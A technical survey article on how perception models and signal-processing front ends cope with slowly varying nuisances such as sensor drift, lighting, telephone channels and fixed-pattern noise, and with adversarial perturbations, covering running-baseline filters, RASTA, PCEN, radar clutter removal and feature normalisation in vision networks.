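# Robustness of learned perception to slowly varying nuisances and to adversarial perturbations

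## Slow nuisances, adversarial perturbations and what a filter does to a signal

Robustness, in machine learning, is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change for reasons unrelated to the right answer. It matters for learned perception, in which a program, usually a neural network, learns from examples to judge what is present from the readings of a camera, a microphone or a chemical sensor. The model learns from readings taken under one set of conditions, but the conditions change in use, and the readings change with them. Some changes come from weather, hardware or the passage of time, and others from a person who wants the model to fail.

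When nothing moves in an empty loading bay, the image from a fixed camera above it still changes. Every pixel value falls as daylight fades over an afternoon, and dust on the lens leaves a faint blotch in the same corner of every frame. Gas sensors have a similar problem, even in a sealed chamber. Metal-oxide sensors, a cheap and common type, change their electrical resistance when a gas reacts with their surface, but the resistance they show for the same gas at the same concentration varies over weeks. This gradual change in a sensor's response to the same stimulus is called drift. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, attribute most of it to ageing, in which the sensor's surface reorganises, and to poisoning, in which earlier gases or other contaminants bind to it. Humidity, temperature and pressure also shift the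 reading. *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?* (2024) adds cross-sensitivity, a sensor's response to substances other than its target.

### What makes a nuisance slow

A nuisance is variation in the input that is irrelevant to the task and that nobody chose in order to cause an error. Whether a variation is a nuisance depends on the task. Fading daylight is a nuisance for a pedestrian detector, but it is the signal that a street-lamp controller measures.

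A nuisance varies slowly if it changes little over the time in which the content of interest changes. The definition is relative. In the recordings that Dennler and colleagues examined, gas flowed for three minutes in each trial and the whole series ran for 16 months, so ageing over months is slow beside a single release of gas. A sensor that takes three minutes to warm up has no such separation. The limiting case is a stationary offset, such as a scratch on the lens, which does not change at all. (Statisticians also apply "stationary" to a quantity that fluctuates around a constant mean with a constant spread, which is a different use of the word.)

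Correlation time puts a number on slowness. It is the time after which a fluctuating quantity has largely lost its dependence on its earlier value. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, needed a nuisance whose speed they could set, so they added artificial noise to videos. In each frame the noise keeps a fraction α of its previous deviation from the mean and adds a fresh random part. The correlation between two frames then decays exponentially with the gap between them, and the correlation time is

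$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \alpha}$$

in frames. With α = 0.5 it is 1.4 frames, with α = 0.99 about 100. At α = 0 every frame gets a new pattern, and at α = 1 a single pattern stays for the whole video and differs only from one video to the next. Lighting, background texture and dust on the lens sit close to that fixed end.

Some theoretical work defines nuisance more narrowly. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) studies models that learn without labels by predicting one observation from its context, such as earlier frames. It assumes that the nuisance in an observation is statistically independent of the context once the signal is known. Electrical noise that starts afresh in every frame meets this assumption, but dust on a lens does not, because the dust in one frame predicts the dust in the next. The proof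 that such models can recover the signal therefore does not cover slow nuisances, although in the paper's simulations the methods mostly tolerated mild violations of the assumption.

### Changes that someone chose

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the model err, usually within a size limit called the perturbation budget, ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example if its distance from the original x is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary (NIST, 2025) sets no size limit and defines an adversarial example as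 any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

The small-change version is a simplification, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it does not match real threats very well. They defend it on the ground that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. It also yields a quantity that a researcher can at least try to compute:

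$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,k)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),k\big)\Big]$$

To measure adversarial robustness, one finds, for each input x with correct label k, the altered version within the budget that gives the model f the largest loss L, then averages these losses over the inputs. Robustness to a nuisance is usually an average over conditions as they occur. The two measures can differ greatly. If a system fails under one condition in a billion, a tester who tries a million random conditions has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker searches for that condition.

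An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Most standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss fastest. A defence can scramble the gradient so that the search stalls even though the harmful inputs still exist. Results against attackers who do not know about the defence are therefore weak evidence of robustness. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence built on filters, reports that an image classifier kept 74.66% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 58.62% at 20/255 against such an uninformed attacker. It rightly describes these figures as an upper bound.

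The definition of an adversarial perturbation doesn't specify how fast it varies. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) attacked networks that recognise human actions by adding a uniform colour offset to each frame and varying the offset from frame to frame. A viewer can mistake this for a change in the lighting. For one clip of a person juggling, which they picked because it was hard to attack, they computed two perturbations that both fooled the network. The one optimised for small size averaged 2.97% of the brightness range and changed by 4.84% between frames. The one optimised for smoothness averaged 7.45% and changed by 2.20%. An attacker can therefore make a perturbation vary more slowly by making it larger, if the limit on its size allows.

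### Why a logarithm turns a gain into an offset

Dimming the light multiplies every reading by the same factor rather than subtracting a constant. The reading is x(t) = g(t)s(t), where g is an unknown gain (the strength of the light, or the sensitivity of the sensor) and s is what the sensor would report at a gain of one. Suppose a pixel reads 50 for bare tarmac and 200 when a white van passes. If the light halves, the readings become 25 and 100. The van now adds 75 instead of 150, and subtracting a baseline cannot restore the original difference.

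After a logarithm it will:

$$\log x(t) = \log g(t) + \log s(t)$$

In natural logarithms, the van adds 1.39, the logarithm of four, in full light and in half light. The dimming lowers the readings with and without the van by the same 0.69. The gain is now an additive offset, and if it is steady or changes slowly, a filter can estimate the offset and subtract it without anyone measuring the light.

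This argument holds only if the gain multiplies the whole reading. If stray light adds a constant b, the logarithm becomes log(gs + b), which does not split into two terms. Logarithms also magnify noise in dark regions, because a step from 1 to 2 changes the output as much as a step from 100 to 200. The subtraction removes any constant part of log s along with log g, so the output describes the scene relative to its own recent average. Gas sensors have both additive and multiplicative errors. Dennler and colleagues describe subtracting the reading at the start of each trial as standard procedure, which removes an offset in the resting reading but does not correct a loss of sensitivity.

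### Frequency in time and frequency across an image

Thomas Stockham, Alan Oppenheim and Ronald Schafer developed this trick at MIT in the 1960s under the name homomorphic filtering. The textbook example is a single photograph. Illumination tends to change gradually across a picture, while reflectance, the share of light that a surface sends back, jumps at the edges of objects. Taking logarithms and removing the gradual part therefore evens out the lighting.

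A "slow" signal can vary gradually over time or across space, and papers on robustness often write "low-frequency" for either. Temporal frequency is how fast one pixel's value changes from frame to frame, and spatial frequency is how fast brightness changes across one frame. A photograph has no time axis, so its low frequencies are gradual changes from pixel to neighbouring pixel. *Deep Edge Filter* (Lee, Lee and Kwak, 2025) subtracts the low-frequency part of a network's internal features and reports gains on images, text, 3D data and audio. The gains on still images can only concern spatial frequency, so they are not evidence that a network should ignore what stays constant over time.

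All four combinations occur:

| | Gradual across the image | Fine-grained across the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant or slow in time** | fading daylight | a scratch on the lens |
| **Fast in time** | a flickering lamp; the attack of Pony and colleagues | sensor noise in low light |

A high-pass filter removes slow components and lets fast ones through. A temporal high-pass filter removes everything in the top row, and a spatial one removes everything in the left-hand column. Fading daylight is the only case that both remove. Gulati and Nemenman drew their fixed noise independently at every pixel, which makes it as fine-grained as an image allows, and held it constant for the whole video. A spatial high-pass filter would let most of that noise through, while a temporal one would remove it within seconds.

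### The running baseline

The simplest temporal high-pass filter keeps a running estimate of the slow part of a signal, its baseline, and subtracts it from each new reading:

$$m(t) = (1-a)\,m(t-1) + a\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = x(t) - m(t)$$

Here x(t) is the reading at frame t (or its logarithm), m(t) is the baseline, y(t) is the output, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the baseline follows the input. With a = 0.05, the newest reading makes up 5% of the baseline, and the weight of each older reading shrinks by 5% per frame. The baseline's memory, calculated with the same formula as the correlation time, is −1/ln 0.95, or 19.5 frames, which is about two thirds of a second for a camera at 30 frames a second.

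Substituting one equation into the other gives a form that is easier to reason with:

$$y(t) = (1-a)\big[\,y(t-1) + x(t) - x(t-1)\,\big]$$

At each frame, the filter uses only the change in the input since the last frame. It adds that change to its previous output and reduces the total by 5%.

When a constant offset appears while the baseline is at zero, the input doesn't change again, so the output only shrinks. After t frames, 0.95^t of the offset is left, which is about half after 14 frames and 4.6% after 60 frames, or two seconds of video. The same happens when a van parks in the loading bay. After two seconds, 4.6% of its contrast with the tarmac remains in the output. When the van eventually drives off, the output jumps to 95% of that contrast with the opposite sign, leaving a ghost of the van that fades at the same rate.

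A drifting sensor is closer to a ramp, a reading that climbs by a fixed amount r per frame. The output settles where the 5% loss balances the new climb, at

$$y = \frac{r(1-a)}{a}$$

For r = 0.001 this is a steady residue of 0.019, even after 1,000 frames, when the raw reading has moved by a whole unit. The residue never goes away, and it is proportional to the slope, so a ramp ten times as steep leaves 0.19.

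At the other extreme, a signal that changes sign every frame barely moves the baseline, so the output alternates at 2(1−a)/(2−a), or 97%, of the input's size.

Real fluctuations fall in between, and the filter has no sharp cutoff. Random noise of the kind that Gulati and Nemenman used, with a correlation time of 1,000 frames, is reduced to about 13% of its typical size. If the correlation time equals the filter's own memory of 19.5 frames, 69% remains. A smaller a moves the cutoff without sharpening it. At a = 0.005 the parked van stays visible for much longer, but so does everything else that is constant. After 60 frames, 74% of an offset remains, and the ramp leaves 0.199 instead of 0.019.

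### Three positions

The recursion splits every reading x(t) = m(t) + y(t) into a slow part, m(t), and a fast part, y(t). A high-pass filter keeps y(t) and discards m(t). *Instant Video Models* (Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues, 2025) inserts the same running average into image networks to steady their behaviour on video, but passes on m(t). This makes the running average a low-pass filter, which removes fast components and lets slow ones through.

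One approach is to subtract whatever changes slowly, because lighting, dirt and ageing are slow and the events of interest are fast. The opposite approach keeps the slow part of the signal, because an object's identity persists while its pixels fluctuate, and fast change is mostly noise or attack. Adversarial training makes no assumption about speed. It trains the model on the worst perturbations that an attack can find within the budget, but risks what *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes as a "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in robustness once an attacker slightly exceeds that budget.

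The choice between the two filters depends on whether the signal changes more slowly or more quickly than the nuisance. *Temporal Regularized Learning* (2026) lists cases that favour keeping the slow part: the sentiment of a review holds steady across its many words, and a patient's state of health changes slowly compared with heartbeat and breathing. When dust sits in front of a moving pendulum, subtracting the slow part works better, because the dust changes more slowly than the pendulum. Neither filter helps with a parked van behind a dirty lens, because the van and the dirt are equally constant.

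A deliberate perturbation has no natural timescale, so an attacker who knows the filter can choose a frequency that the filter passes. Subtracting the running baseline leaves 97% of an offset that flips sign every frame, and it can amplify a perturbation timed against the baseline. A low-pass filter is similarly vulnerable to slow perturbations.

Someone who controls the inputs to an adaptive system also has some control over how it adapts. The running baseline is a very small example. It updates continuously from unlabelled inputs, so someone could shift it by feeding it a slow ramp. Larger systems that re-estimate their internal statistics or weights during use are open to the same kind of influence, which can affect more of their processing than one subtracted number.

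## The case for subtracting what changes slowly: speech, infrared and radar sensors

Speech engineers met the problem of a fixed nuisance early, because a telephone recogniser gets a different line and handset on nearly every call. Each line strengthens some frequencies and weakens others in a pattern that hardly changes during the call, while speech sounds change several times a second. Infrared cameras and indoor radars have the same problem. The camera's detector error stays fixed while the view moves, and the radar's strongest echoes come from walls. Engineers in all three fields subtract each channel's recent average, much as gas-sensor engineers subtract the reading at the start of a trial.

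Subtracting the average assumes that, over the averaging window, the nuisance barely changes and the content varies so much that its own average carries nothing the task needs. Where this holds, the method is hard to beat, because it needs no examples from the new condition, no labels and no measurement of the nuisance. The alternative is to train on every condition in advance. Hermansky, Morgan and Kohn call this expensive and seldom exhaustive in *Auditory model for parametrization of speech*, a patent on one of the best-known speech filters.

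### Cancelling a telephone line

A typical recogniser cuts speech into overlapping windows of about 20 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in a few dozen frequency bands. If the line passes a share G(f) of the energy in band f, the measured energy is X(t,f) = G(f)S(t,f), where S is the energy of the speech itself. The logarithm turns G into an additive constant. Many recognisers then apply a cosine transform across the bands, which gives the cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the spectrum's shape. The transform is linear, so the constant stays a constant, written h here:

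$$c_X(t) = c_S(t) + h$$

Cepstral mean subtraction averages the coefficients over the utterance and subtracts the result:

$$c_X(t) - \bar c_X = \big(c_S(t) + h\big) - \big(\bar c_S + h\big) = c_S(t) - \bar c_S$$

Subtraction removes the line's contribution, whatever its value. If the training recordings are processed the same way, a line that was not in them produces the same numbers as one that was.

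The subtraction also removes the average of the speech itself, which matters little in a long sentence but a great deal in a single word. Suppose speech contains about ten distinct sounds a second, each an independent draw with standard deviation σ. The mean of a ten-second sentence then typically differs from the speaker's long-run average by about σ/10. For a half-second "yes", the difference is about σ/√5, or 45% of σ, and much of it reflects which word was spoken. If the recording contains only a single held vowel, the subtraction leaves only zeros.

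The usual remedy for short utterances is to carry the mean over from earlier in the call, or to start from the average of the training data and let the new frames gradually outweigh it. Long pauses also cause trouble because they pull the mean towards the background. In *Reduced Channel Dependence for Speech Recognition*, a 1992 study from the research institute SRI, Murveit, Butzberger and Weintraub object that methods based on a sentence average need a reliable speech detector. Such a detector is difficult to build when the microphone is open and there are other sounds in the room.

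### RASTA, step by step

RASTA, from "relative spectral", replaces the sentence average with a filter that runs as the speech arrives. In *Compensation for the effect of the communication channel in auditory-like analysis*, Hermansky, Morgan and colleagues (1991) started from the observation that human hearing responds little to a steady sound and mostly to relative changes. They wrote that their technique seemed to cope well with realistic speech and channels. The patent describes a test in which a high-pass filter distorted an utterance, and the estimated spectrum changed about a tenth as much with RASTA as without it.

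The patent sets out the procedure. A program computes the power spectrum of each window and pools it into 18 bands that approximate the ear's frequency resolution. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy, then filters each band's sequence of values over time. The later steps adjust for the ear's unequal sensitivity to different frequencies, compress the range, undo the logarithm and fit a smooth curve to the spectrum. Only the filtering over time is new. Hermansky and Morgan published the full account in 1994, and *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition* (2021) reprints their transfer function. With its constant factor of 0.1 multiplied out, and z⁻¹ standing for a delay of one frame, it is:

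$$H(z) = z^{4}\cdot\frac{0.2 + 0.1z^{-1} - 0.1z^{-3} - 0.2z^{-4}}{1 - 0.98z^{-1}}$$

The factor z⁴ merely shifts the output four frames earlier, which a live system cannot do. Without it, the filter is a short recipe for each band:

$$y(t) = 0.98\,y(t-1) + 0.1\,\big[\,2x(t) + x(t-1) - x(t-3) - 2x(t-4)\,\big]$$

The bracket times 0.1 is the slope of the straight line that best fits the last five frames. A fixed telephone line adds a constant, which has no slope, so it contributes nothing once the filter has settled. The first term keeps a running sum of the slopes, which rebuilds the shape of the original curve, but the sum loses 2% per frame, so slow changes don't accumulate.

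RASTA is a band-pass filter on modulation frequency, which is how fast the energy in a band rises and falls, not the pitch of the sound. The patent gives cut-offs of 0.26 and 12.8 Hz. At 100 frames a second, the gain calculated from the formula is 30% at 0.1 Hz, 97% at 4 Hz, 70% at 12.8 Hz and zero at 29 Hz. The filter also removes fast changes, mainly to smooth out artefacts of cutting the signal into windows.

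The band is well placed. In *On properties of modulation spectrum for robust automatic speech recognition*, Kanedera, Hermansky and Arai (1998) filtered speech in many different ways and found that most of the useful linguistic information lies between 1 and 16 Hz, with the dominant part near 4 Hz, roughly the syllable rate.

### What the filter gained, and where it stopped

Murveit and colleagues at SRI independently tested a simpler version of the filter, which, apart from a constant factor, is the running baseline with a = 0.03. They compared it with their standard processing, which did not correct for the channel. The figures are word error rates in per cent.

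| Test recordings | Standard | RASTA |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone digits, men | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Same, through an added band-pass filter | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| Telephone digits, women | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Same, through an added band-pass filter | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| One speaker, microphone used in training | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Same sentences, a different handset | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Desktop microphone, recorded at MIT | 22.5 | 23.7 |
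| Desktop microphone, recorded at Carnegie Mellon | 90.7 | 61.6 |

The digit results clearly demonstrate RASTA's advantage. The added filter more than tripled the standard system's errors but did not change the RASTA system's. The handset result supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from 352 words spoken by one person, with 31 errors against 17.

Desktop microphones also pick up room noise, which adds to the speech as stray light adds to a pixel, so the logarithm no longer turns the line's effect into a constant. Say a band of speech has energy 100 in loud moments and 1 in quiet ones, and the room noise has energy 1. If the line halves the speech energy but not the noise, the loud reading goes from 101 to 51 and the quiet one from 2 to 1.5. The logarithm of the loud reading falls by 0.68, and that of the quiet one by only 0.29. According to *Adverse Conditions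 and ASR Techniques for Robust Speech User Interface* (2013), both RASTA and mean subtraction work against unknown linear filtering only when there is no additive noise.

The slight rise in error on the MIT recordings is weak evidence against RASTA, because one of the five speakers accounts for it. Without that speaker, RASTA would have lowered the error slightly. When Murveit and colleagues first estimated the clean speech energies with a separate noise-reduction method and then applied RASTA, the error fell to 15.1% on the MIT recordings and 36.1% on the Carnegie Mellon ones, lower than either step achieved alone. Hermansky, Morgan and Hirsch (1993) instead replaced the logarithm with a function that is nearly linear for small energies and logarithmic for large ones. With this change, a recogniser trained on clean speech did about as well as one trained on the known noise when both kinds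 of distortion were present.

The filter fails on echoes for another reason. In a reverberant room, sound from one window spills into many later ones, and a constant per band can't represent that. In *Recognizing Reverberant Speech with RASTA-PLP*, Kingsbury and Morgan found that people had a word error rate of 6.1% on a highly reverberant test set, far lower than the RASTA recognisers' rates.

The filter distorts even good recordings. The 1994 version halves any steady level in 34 frames, about a third of a second, so a drawn-out vowel fades while the speaker is still holding it. The filtered value of each sound also depends on the sound before it. *Enhancement of a Text-Independent Speaker Verification System by using Feature Combination* (2024), which uses a variant with 0.94 in place of 0.98, notes that RASTA features sometimes do worse on clean speech. That variant halves a steady level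 in only 11 frames. Engineers can move the constant towards 1 to protect long sounds, but the filter then recovers more slowly from a change of line. They can also start the filter in the silence before the speech, as the patent recommends, so that the start-up transient dies away before the first word.

### Normalising the spread as well as the mean

Noise that fills in the quiet moments also narrows the range of the log energies. In the example above, the gap between loud and quiet shrinks from 4.61 to 3.92 before the line has any effect. Variance normalisation widens the range again by dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation over the utterance. It corrects only the overall width, and short utterances degrade it even more than they degrade mean subtraction, because a standard deviation takes more data to estimate than a mean.

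Daniel Ellis of Columbia University and two colleagues at the University of Washington combined mean subtraction, variance normalisation and a smoothing filter, and tested the combination on seven kinds of speech features, including RASTA's. Most benefited, though by different amounts. The smoothing filter removes fast changes, and low-pass filters like it are also used to defend speech recognisers against deliberate attacks.

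### Filters learned from data

Hermansky and Morgan tuned their filter by hand on a fairly small set of noisy telephone digits, so it is unclear whether the band suits speech in general or only those recordings. Avendano, van Vuuren and Hermansky (1996), in *Data Based Filter Design for RASTA-like Channel Normalization in ASR*, later derived such filters from data, by optimisation and by linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of inputs that best separates labelled classes.

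In 2015, Pešán, Burget and colleagues made the filters the first layer of a neural network in *DNN derived filters for processing of modulation spectrum of speech*. They trained it on six hours of American English with background music and babble, without explicitly training it to remove slow change. Most of the eight filters it learned suppress modulation below 1 Hz, and all of them weaken it above about 20 Hz. This closeness to the hand-made band is the best evidence that the band reflects speech rather than its designers' preferences.

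The gain in accuracy was small. With eight learned filters, the system identified 56.1% of phonemes correctly, against 55.5% with the best fixed set, which needed 31 filters. The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of about 10%, which these best-case figures do not support, although the learned filters had a wider lead when both systems used only a few filters.

One result from the same experiment counts against subtracting the slow part of speech. When the network was limited to one filter per band, it learned a low-pass filter, a weighted average over 61 frames, and got 26% of phonemes right. With two filters, it learned band-pass shapes and reached 42.3%. With three, it learned one low-pass filter and two band-pass filters and reached 47.1%. The slow part of speech evidently helps a recogniser, and a system with room for several filters can keep some of it.

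*Multi-resolution RASTA filtering for TANDEM-based ASR* (Hermansky and Fousek, 2005) had already replaced the single filter with a bank of band-pass filters of different widths. Every filter gives zero for a constant input, so the bank ignores a fixed line. Word errors on a digits task fell by about 30% in relative terms.

### PCEN and the recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Smart speakers brought a new version of the problem: a person across the room is much fainter than one beside the device. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, proposed per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which divides by a running baseline instead of subtracting one from a logarithm. With E the energy in a band and M its running baseline, which follows E at a smoothing rate s, the calculation has two steps:

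$$G = \frac{E}{(M + \epsilon)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \mathrm{PCEN} = (G + \delta)^{r} - \delta^{r}$$

The small constant ε (here not an attacker's budget) prevents division by zero. If α = 1, a change in loudness multiplies E and M by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. At α = 0.98, a hundredfold drop in energy lowers the ratio by only 9%. The constants δ and r compress large values and leave small ones almost linear, so faint noise is not magnified as it would be by a logarithm. With α = 1, δ = 2 and r = 0.5, the output is 0.32 for a steady hum at any volume and 2.05 for a sound ten times as strong as its baseline.

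The survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021) notes that every operation in PCEN is differentiable, so its constants can be trained along with the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues reported significant gains on noisy and distant recordings with fixed constants, and further gains with trained ones.

PCEN is still in use. *EdgeSpot* (2026), a small model that recognises keywords from a few examples, learns α, δ, r and the smoothing rate s during training and shares them across all bands. In early tests, adding PCEN alone improved its results on recordings from a different source than the training data, the kind of mismatch PCEN is meant to handle. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) develops an adaptive version.

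Large recognisers can rely on varied training data instead of subtraction. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, takes in log band energies without subtracting each band's average over the recording, and relies on 680,000 hours of training audio to cover different microphones. A few organisations can now afford the kind of training that the RASTA patent dismissed as seldom exhaustive, so explicit subtraction is now most clearly useful in small models with little data.

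### Infrared cameras and the ghost of a still scene

An infrared camera has hundreds of thousands of detectors, each with its own gain and offset, which drift as the camera warms up. These differences cause fixed-pattern noise, a grainy or striped pattern that stays in place in the image while the scene moves. Many cameras correct for it by briefly closing a shutter of uniform temperature and recording each detector's output, but the camera can't see the scene while the shutter is closed.

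Temporal high-pass correction needs no shutter. The camera's processor keeps a running baseline for each detector and subtracts it from that detector's reading. If the camera pans around, every detector receives much the same mixture of warm and cold over a few minutes, so a difference between two baselines must come from the detectors. Dividing by each detector's running spread also corrects the gain, by the same reasoning as variance normalisation in speech.

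The baseline has to adapt slowly enough to absorb little of the scene, but fast enough to follow the detectors' drift. With a = 0.001 at 30 frames a second, it has a memory of 33 seconds. If the camera's movement gives each detector a largely new piece of the scene every second, the scene still leaves an imprint on the baseline of about 17% of the scene's typical variation.

When the camera stops moving, the premise fails, and a still object fades into the baseline as the parked van did. Suppose a person 4 degrees warmer than the wall sits in front of this camera. After 33 seconds, the corrected image shows a difference of only 1.5 degrees, because the baseline has absorbed the other 2.5. When the person leaves, the image shows a dark figure in the empty chair, 2.5 degrees colder than the wall. The figure takes another 23 seconds to fade by half. Engineers call this ghosting, and it is worse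 than a loss of contrast because the image now contains an object that isn't there.

One remedy is to update a detector's baseline only while its reading is changing, so that a still person is never absorbed into it, but the detector's drift then goes uncorrected while the view is still. Another is to estimate how the camera moved between two frames and compare the readings of detectors that viewed the same point in turn. This separates the detector's effect from the scene directly, but the camera must move and the estimate of its motion must be accurate. A third remedy relies on fixed-pattern noise being fine-grained while most warm objects are smooth. If the baseline includes only the difference between each pixel and its neighbours, the interior of a still person's image is preserved and only the outline leaves a ghost.

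### Radar and the person who stands still

A wall returns a far stronger echo than a person does. Radar engineers call unwanted echoes like the wall's clutter, and the oldest way to remove clutter is to subtract each echo from the next. An echo has a strength and a phase (its position within the wave's cycle), which depends on the distance travelled. The wall's echo has the same strength and phase every time, so subtraction leaves zero.

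An indoor radar operating at 60 GHz has a wavelength of 5 mm. If it sends a thousand pulses a second, a person walking towards it at half a metre a second comes 0.5 mm closer between pulses, which shifts the phase of the echo by 72 degrees. Subtracting successive echoes then leaves a signal 1.18 times as strong as the walker's echo and removes the stationary room. It also almost entirely removes a person who is standing still, because breathing moves the chest by perhaps 5 mm, but so slowly that successive echoes differ by at most about 1%.

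A slow running baseline does better. Over ten seconds, breathing moves the chest back and forth through a full wavelength, so the phase of its echo takes many values, which largely cancel in the average. The baseline absorbs only about a fifth of the chest's echo, and the rest stays in the output, where a program can look for a rhythm of around 15 cycles a minute. Radar can find a sleeping person this way. The method fails for anyone whose chest movement is too small or hidden from the radar, and it needs several breaths to detect someone. Designers therefore also have the system store tracks. If a person walked to a chair and no track leads away, the system treats the chair as occupied and stops updating the baseline there.

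Deleting radar echoes from static objects has more serious consequences on the road. A car's computer can recognise these objects because they approach at the car's own speed. Some adaptive cruise controls ignore them so that the car won't brake for bridges and road signs, and their manuals warn that the system may not react to a stationary vehicle ahead. The usual remedy is to add a camera, which can distinguish a stopped lorry from a bridge even when their echoes are alike.

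### When the nuisance jumps

A nuisance can stay constant for minutes and then change suddenly, as when a caller switches from handset to speakerphone, an infrared camera changes its gain range, or someone moves a chair in front of a radar. A high-pass filter passes the jump as if it were content. With the 1994 RASTA constants, half of the new offset remains after a third of a second and a tenth after 1.1 seconds, long enough to say several words. Sentence-level mean subtraction handles the jump worse. If the caller switches halfway through a sentence, the mean lies midway between the handset and speakerphone offsets, so every frame carries an error of half their difference. The radar shows the moved chair as two objects, one at its new position and one at its old position.

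Engineers respond by varying how fast the baseline adapts. A program watches for a shift in many bands or pixels at once, which ordinary speech or a moving person seldom produces, and then restarts the average or raises *a* for a few frames. For the chair, it can quickly absorb an echo into the baseline once the echo has been steady for some time and shows no sign of breathing. The threshold is a compromise because some content is also sudden and broad. For example, an infrared camera that resets its baseline whenever the whole image brightens will also subtract a fire that fills the view.

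## Removing the shift inside a vision network

A telephone line adds one unknown constant to each frequency band, so a speech engineer knows exactly what to subtract. An image network computes thousands of internal quantities from each picture, and fog changes most of them at once. The usual approach still treats fog like the telephone line's effect, as a shift in the mean and spread of each quantity that a program can remove without knowing the cause. Researchers do this by filtering the quantities, remeasuring their means and spreads during use, or building units that respond mainly to change.

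### How haze moves a feature

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels $x_i$ by learned weights $w_i$ and adds up the products. The sum, y, is the filter's response, and the responses at all positions form a channel. Perez and Yu (2025), in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, model lighting and haze as a gain g and an offset o, so that every pixel x becomes gx + o. Haze lowers the gain and adds scattered light to every pixel. The response becomes

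$$y' = g\,y + o\,W, \qquad W = \sum_i w_i$$

If the responses have mean μ and standard deviation σ in clear weather, they have mean gμ + oW and standard deviation gσ in haze.

Most convolutional networks then apply batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer computes the mean and standard deviation from each batch of images. In use, it applies fixed values saved from training. A response that would be z in clear weather then comes out in haze as

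$$z' = g\,z + \frac{(g-1)\mu + oW}{\sigma}$$

If pixels average 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a filter's weights sum to 2, the filter's mean response μ is 0.8. Suppose its standard deviation σ is 0.4. Haze with a gain of 0.7 and an offset of 0.3 then moves the normalised mean from 0 to 0.9 and shrinks the normalised standard deviation from 1 to 0.7. Many networks next set all negative values to zero. If the responses follow a bell curve, this step zeroes half of them in clear weather but only about 10% in haze. No single gain and offset can undo the resulting distortion in the next layer's input, so correcting the shifted means and variances deeper in the network repairs only part of the damage.

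Kaku, Mohan and colleagues (2020) measured this mismatch in *Be Like Water*. On ordinary test photographs, normalising with the saved values gave channels with means close to 0 and standard deviations close to 1. On corrupted photographs, many channels were far from both. The same happened with motion-sensor recordings of surgeons and stroke patients, where the nuisance was each person's own way of moving.

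### Filtering the features

Perez and Yu remove the offset by normalising each filter's weights. They scale the positive weights to sum to 1 and the negative weights to sum to −1. Any filter with both signs then has W = 0, so the offset no longer affects its response. They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under a strong offset, the accuracy of ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, while that of the version with normalised filters fell from 73.2% to 67.0%.

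That offset was as large as the whole brightness range, which would saturate a real camera, so the test is better evidence about the arithmetic than about weather. On real low-light photographs the improvement was smaller, from 28.3% to 34.2%. Training on altered images can also provide much of the robustness. When Perez and Yu trained small networks on random gains and offsets of up to 10%, the standard network matched the normalised one under moderate changes. Under the strong offset, the standard network still scored lower, at 76.9% against 90.8%.

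The Deep Edge Filter of Lee and colleagues removes a local offset from the channels of one chosen layer. With h for the values in a channel and LPF for a low-pass filter, here a local average, it computes

$$F(h) = h - \mathrm{LPF}(h)$$

In the main image experiments, the average covers a window of 11 by 11 positions. The network must be trained from scratch with the filter in place. Filtering at several layers discarded too much information for training to work. The filter works over space, not time, so it treats a year-old stain on the lens the same as a new one.

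Lee and colleagues used standard test sets of photographs with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. The figures below are percentage accuracies at the strongest setting. The last column shows accuracy after the network re-estimated its normalisation statistics (channel means and variances) from the corrupted images.

| Images | Network | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, statistics re-estimated |
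|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Standard | 91.9 | 49.6 | 73.8 |
| | With edge filter | 90.8 | 57.7 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Standard | 69.8 | 26.2 | 46.6 |
| | With edge filter | 65.4 | 36.4 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet200 (200 classes) | Standard | 58.8 | 2.0 | 23.9 |
| | With edge filter | 55.5 | 2.1 | 25.8 |

The gain of 8 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is unlikely to be chance, because the standard network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points over five training runs. The extra computation does not explain the gain either, since replacing the filter with a trainable layer of the same size lowered accuracy to 46.9%. But re-estimating the statistics without the filter raises accuracy by 24 points, and adding the filter then raises it by only 1.5 more. The two methods appear to remove much of the same shift. On ImageNet200, the filter without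 re-estimation adds almost nothing, and accuracy with or without the filter is barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

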